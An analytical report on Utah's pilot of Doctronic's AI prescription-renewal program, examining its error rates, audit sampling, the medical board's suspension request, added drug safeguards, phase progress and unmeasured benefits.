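The second row assumes that the program recommended renewal for every request, which it did not, so the true rate of such objections is higher than 0.6%. The first row is closer to the May figures. If the 13 cases were all the recommended renewals that neither physician approved, and their share was 3% as in May, reviewers would have read about 430 recommended renewals.

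These rates count only the renewals that both physicians objected to, so the program's error rate could be higher. If each physician independently recognised 60% of bad renewals, both would recognise only 36% of them, and 13 agreed objections would point to about 36 bad renewals. But some of the 13 may have been matters of judgement on which a third doctor would have agreed with the program.

No published source breaks down the 13 renewals by how dangerous they were. Doctronic's early analyses rated its disagreements no higher than "minor-to-moderate" risk, and the state's later slides describe the risk as generally mild. If reviewers read 600 renewals, recognised every serious error and found none, the rate of serious errors could still be as high as one in 200. A program that averages one serious error per 1,000 decisions would have a 55% chance of making none in 600 renewals.

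Even that calculation may overstate the strength of the evidence, because it counts every renewal as independent. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back almost immediately for a second prescription and sometimes a third, so 600 renewals could come from far fewer than 600 patients.

The 13 objections also provide a test of the argument for withdrawal. Because the pilot was still in its first phase, physicians could stop these renewals before the pharmacy received them. In the second phase, physicians would have seen them only afterwards. In the third phase, a random 10% audit would have included one or two of the 13 on average, with a 25% chance of including none. With a 5% audit, that chance rises to 51%. An auditor might still have learned that the program sometimes makes this kind of mistake, but nearly all the patients would have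 received the disputed medicine.

### Who has checked the company's figures

Michelle Mello pointed out in early commentary on the pilot that there was little information about the system's performance and no plan for an independent evaluation, according to *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute. The state has since started an independent evaluation. By October, ten volunteer clinicians, rather than an official auditor, were reviewing the company's figures, according to Nonalgorithmic.

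How many errors the auditors can find depends on whether they read cases on which Doctronic's physicians and the program agreed. The state has not explained which cases the auditors read, or whether they see the earlier verdicts before reaching their own.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it verifies the key figures "rather than accepting them". But the May percentages, 91% and 97%, came out before the outside review had published any findings, so for now they are the company's own results.

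### No reported incident and no harm

Doctronic has said that its pilot caused no adverse events. The state said only, early on, that nobody had reported a serious safety incident to it. Both could have said this even if the pilot had harmed patients, as long as nobody had linked the harm to the pilot.

No published account describes Doctronic contacting every patient after a renewal or comparing its patients' later hospital visits with those of similar patients. The state says only that the company's doctors will follow up with patients "as needed".

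The absence of reported reactions is also weak evidence of safety, because doctors report so few drug reactions. In Hazell and Shakir's review, the median share of reactions that went unreported was 94%. If that rate applied in Utah and ten of Doctronic's patients had suffered a reaction, there would be a 54% chance that none of the ten had been reported. The ten reactions are hypothetical. Most of the drugs on the list have long safety records, and most of these patients had taken their medicine before.

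Physicians in the first phase could refuse any renewal they thought unsafe, so good patient outcomes were partly their work as well as the program's. To learn how the program would have performed alone, the state has to examine the recommendations that doctors changed and find out what would have happened to those patients otherwise. The patients' actual outcomes can't show this because the doctors' changes protected them.

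A better study would use pharmacy and insurance records to follow every patient for several months after a renewal, including those who never returned to the app. It would need a comparison group, because some people on blood thinners will bleed no matter who renews their prescriptions. With fewer than 600 completed renewals, such a study could probably detect a large increase in common side effects but not a rare fatal mistake.

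### The medical board's call for suspension

In a letter dated 20 April 2026 and signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) strongly recommended suspending the pilot immediately. The signatories objected that the state had told them about the agreement only after the system was live. They also argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical decision, without which a patient may stay on an outdated or less effective treatment for months or years.

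The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a physician still approved every renewal. They also criticised the board's procedure, because Utah law requires public bodies to make such decisions in open meetings. But they invited the board to study the agreement and escalation figures with them and to comment on future proposals.

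The physician's presence did not resolve the board's wider objection, because the pilot is meant to test whether that physician's involvement can be reduced. The reply described the program as "already operating safely at the standard of care". Two weeks later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote that the safety of AI renewals in a real population could not yet "be characterized with confidence". The two statements are compatible only if the first refers to the program with its doctors and the second to the AI without them.

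Other organisations sided with the board. Public Citizen (2026), an American consumer advocacy group, wrote to the office on 13 May in support of suspension. The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, objected to any plan for AI to approve renewals without a physician's review at the time. It warned in a letter that agreement rates "do not, standing alone, establish that the tool is safe" for independent use. It also argued that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

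The College is right about agreement rates, but a clinician working through a queue of refill requests misses that chance too. It would therefore be fairest to compare Doctronic's patients with people who renew their prescriptions in the usual ways, including those who run out of medicine while waiting.

The dispute has given the board more influence. The state has asked it to help evaluate about 40 new proposals. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), Nolla Health was the first company to meet the board before receiving approval. A physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions. This avoids one weakness of Doctronic's arrangement, in which the reviewers work for the company.

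### Changes to the drugs and safeguards

In its May memorandum, the office responded to the clinical criticism by proposing to remove the heart-rhythm drug flecainide from the program and add checks for several other drugs. For apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which all raise the risk of bleeding, the program would ask about warning signs before every refill and send the patient to a physician if any answer was yes. The first refill would last only 30 days. A physician would see the patient after about 90 days to check kidney function and whether the drug was still needed, then review the case twice a year.

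Patients on long-term prednisone would see a physician by day 60 and every three months after that. The physician would check for harms that develop slowly, including raised blood sugar and thinning bones, which a program could easily miss if it relied only on how the patient feels that day.

The memorandum also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office wanted the malpractice clause removed and the cap lifted for claims about renewals.

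It is less clear which of these proposals took effect. Doctronic can no longer renew flecainide or butalbital, according to the office's list of contract changes. The slides for the medical board mention new requirements on health records, a clearer process for certain drugs and updated liability terms, without details. But according to Nonalgorithmic, the critics who wrote in JAMA Internal Medicine at the end of August reported that the terms still capped damages and denied any physician–patient relationship.

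The state made these changes without waiting for a patient to be hurt. Doctors and pharmacists recognised the dangers by reading the drug list, which is much faster than waiting for a rare error to appear in a sample. Outside security testing also helped the office look for weaknesses before the program ran with less supervision.

But if the program now asks patients on blood thinners new questions, renewals from before the change can't show whether it handles their answers correctly. The office has not said whether it restarted the count for those drugs.

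### How far each pilot has got

Doctronic's pilot had to refill at least 250 prescriptions in all nine drug classes before leaving its first phase. It had not done so by 27 April (Deseret News, 2026), and Fierce Healthcare reported that it was still in that phase seven months after its January launch.

The office has since said that each group of drugs can advance separately, with its approval. If only the renewals completed by the AI count, fewer than 600 in all, at most two of the nine groups could have reached 250 by the end of September. The nine groups together averaged fewer than 67 renewals a month. At that pace, every group would not qualify until late 2028, even if demand were spread evenly. The pilot would have to end in October 2028 even with two 12-month extensions, the most the office can grant. Demand may grow, and the less popular drugs could stay under full review.

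No public account reports that a group has moved to the second phase, and accounts differ on what that phase would involve. The contract and the state's reply to the board describe physicians reviewing renewals soon after they are issued, and the contract requires this for each of the next 1,000 patients. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in the second phase. If that reflects a change of plan, Doctronic would go straight from full review to a sample audit.

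It is also unclear whether the office has extended the agreement, whose first term ended in October 2026. Patients could use the service for only about the last nine months of that term. On 19 November, Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available, but there appears to be no public announcement of an extension or a closure. The office must report to the legislature on its agreements before 30 November each year, so its 2026 report should show whether it extended this one.

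The other pilots have published even less:

| Pilot | Latest public position | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Review before issue, seven months after launch | Agreement rates, total requests and 13 safety objections |
| Legion Health | Agreement reported in April; no phase change announced | None published |
| Nolla Health | Began on 5 October; no phase change announced | None published |
| August AI | Approved in October; must start with review before issue | None published |
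| Expect Fitness | Approved in October; must start with review before issue | None published |

Therefore, none of the five programs is known to have passed a phase gate. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires monthly reports from Legion on agreement and adverse outcomes, so it should know whether that program has met its 98% mark. HealthDay reports that August AI and Expect Fitness need written approval from regulators before they can reduce human oversight. Regulators could reasonably publish the supporting figures in those approvals.

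### Benefits are still mostly unmeasured

In January, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* said the pilot was tracking safety, how promptly patients got refills, whether they kept taking their medicine, satisfaction, clinicians' workload and costs. The state promised to share the findings publicly.

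Three months later, the office had no robust evidence of benefits because it had left measuring most of them for later phases. It had heard favourable anecdotes about round-the-clock access and help in several languages, and some pharmacists found the service convenient. Pavelle has since called repeat use "off the charts" without giving a number. Patients who return probably like a $4 service that saves them an appointment, but repeat use doesn't show whether they would otherwise have gone without the medicine.

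The possible benefit is large, since Pavelle attributes about 30% of patients' failure to take their medicines to difficulty getting a prescription. To find out how much of that Doctronic removes, researchers would have to compare the gaps between refills before and after patients joined, and track similar patients who did not join over the same period. Pharmacy records could supply most of the data without any change to the program.

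The pilot can't yet have saved physicians much time either. For every 1,000 cases in the May figures, physicians gave a first opinion on all 1,000 and a second opinion on about 65. Under a 10% sample audit, they would read about 72 of the recommended renewals and all 280 escalated cases. That would cut their work by two-thirds, and escalations would make up four-fifths of the rest.

Once the audit begins, the company can therefore save more by escalating fewer cases than by auditing fewer. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases where it was overly cautious. That would help patients if the program could tell the 87 needless escalations from the 193 justified ones. If it can't, relaxing the rules will turn some justified escalations into wrong approvals. The office says its agreements ensure that a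 company gains nothing by escalating less, but a company that pays doctors to read escalated cases saves money when it escalates fewer of them.
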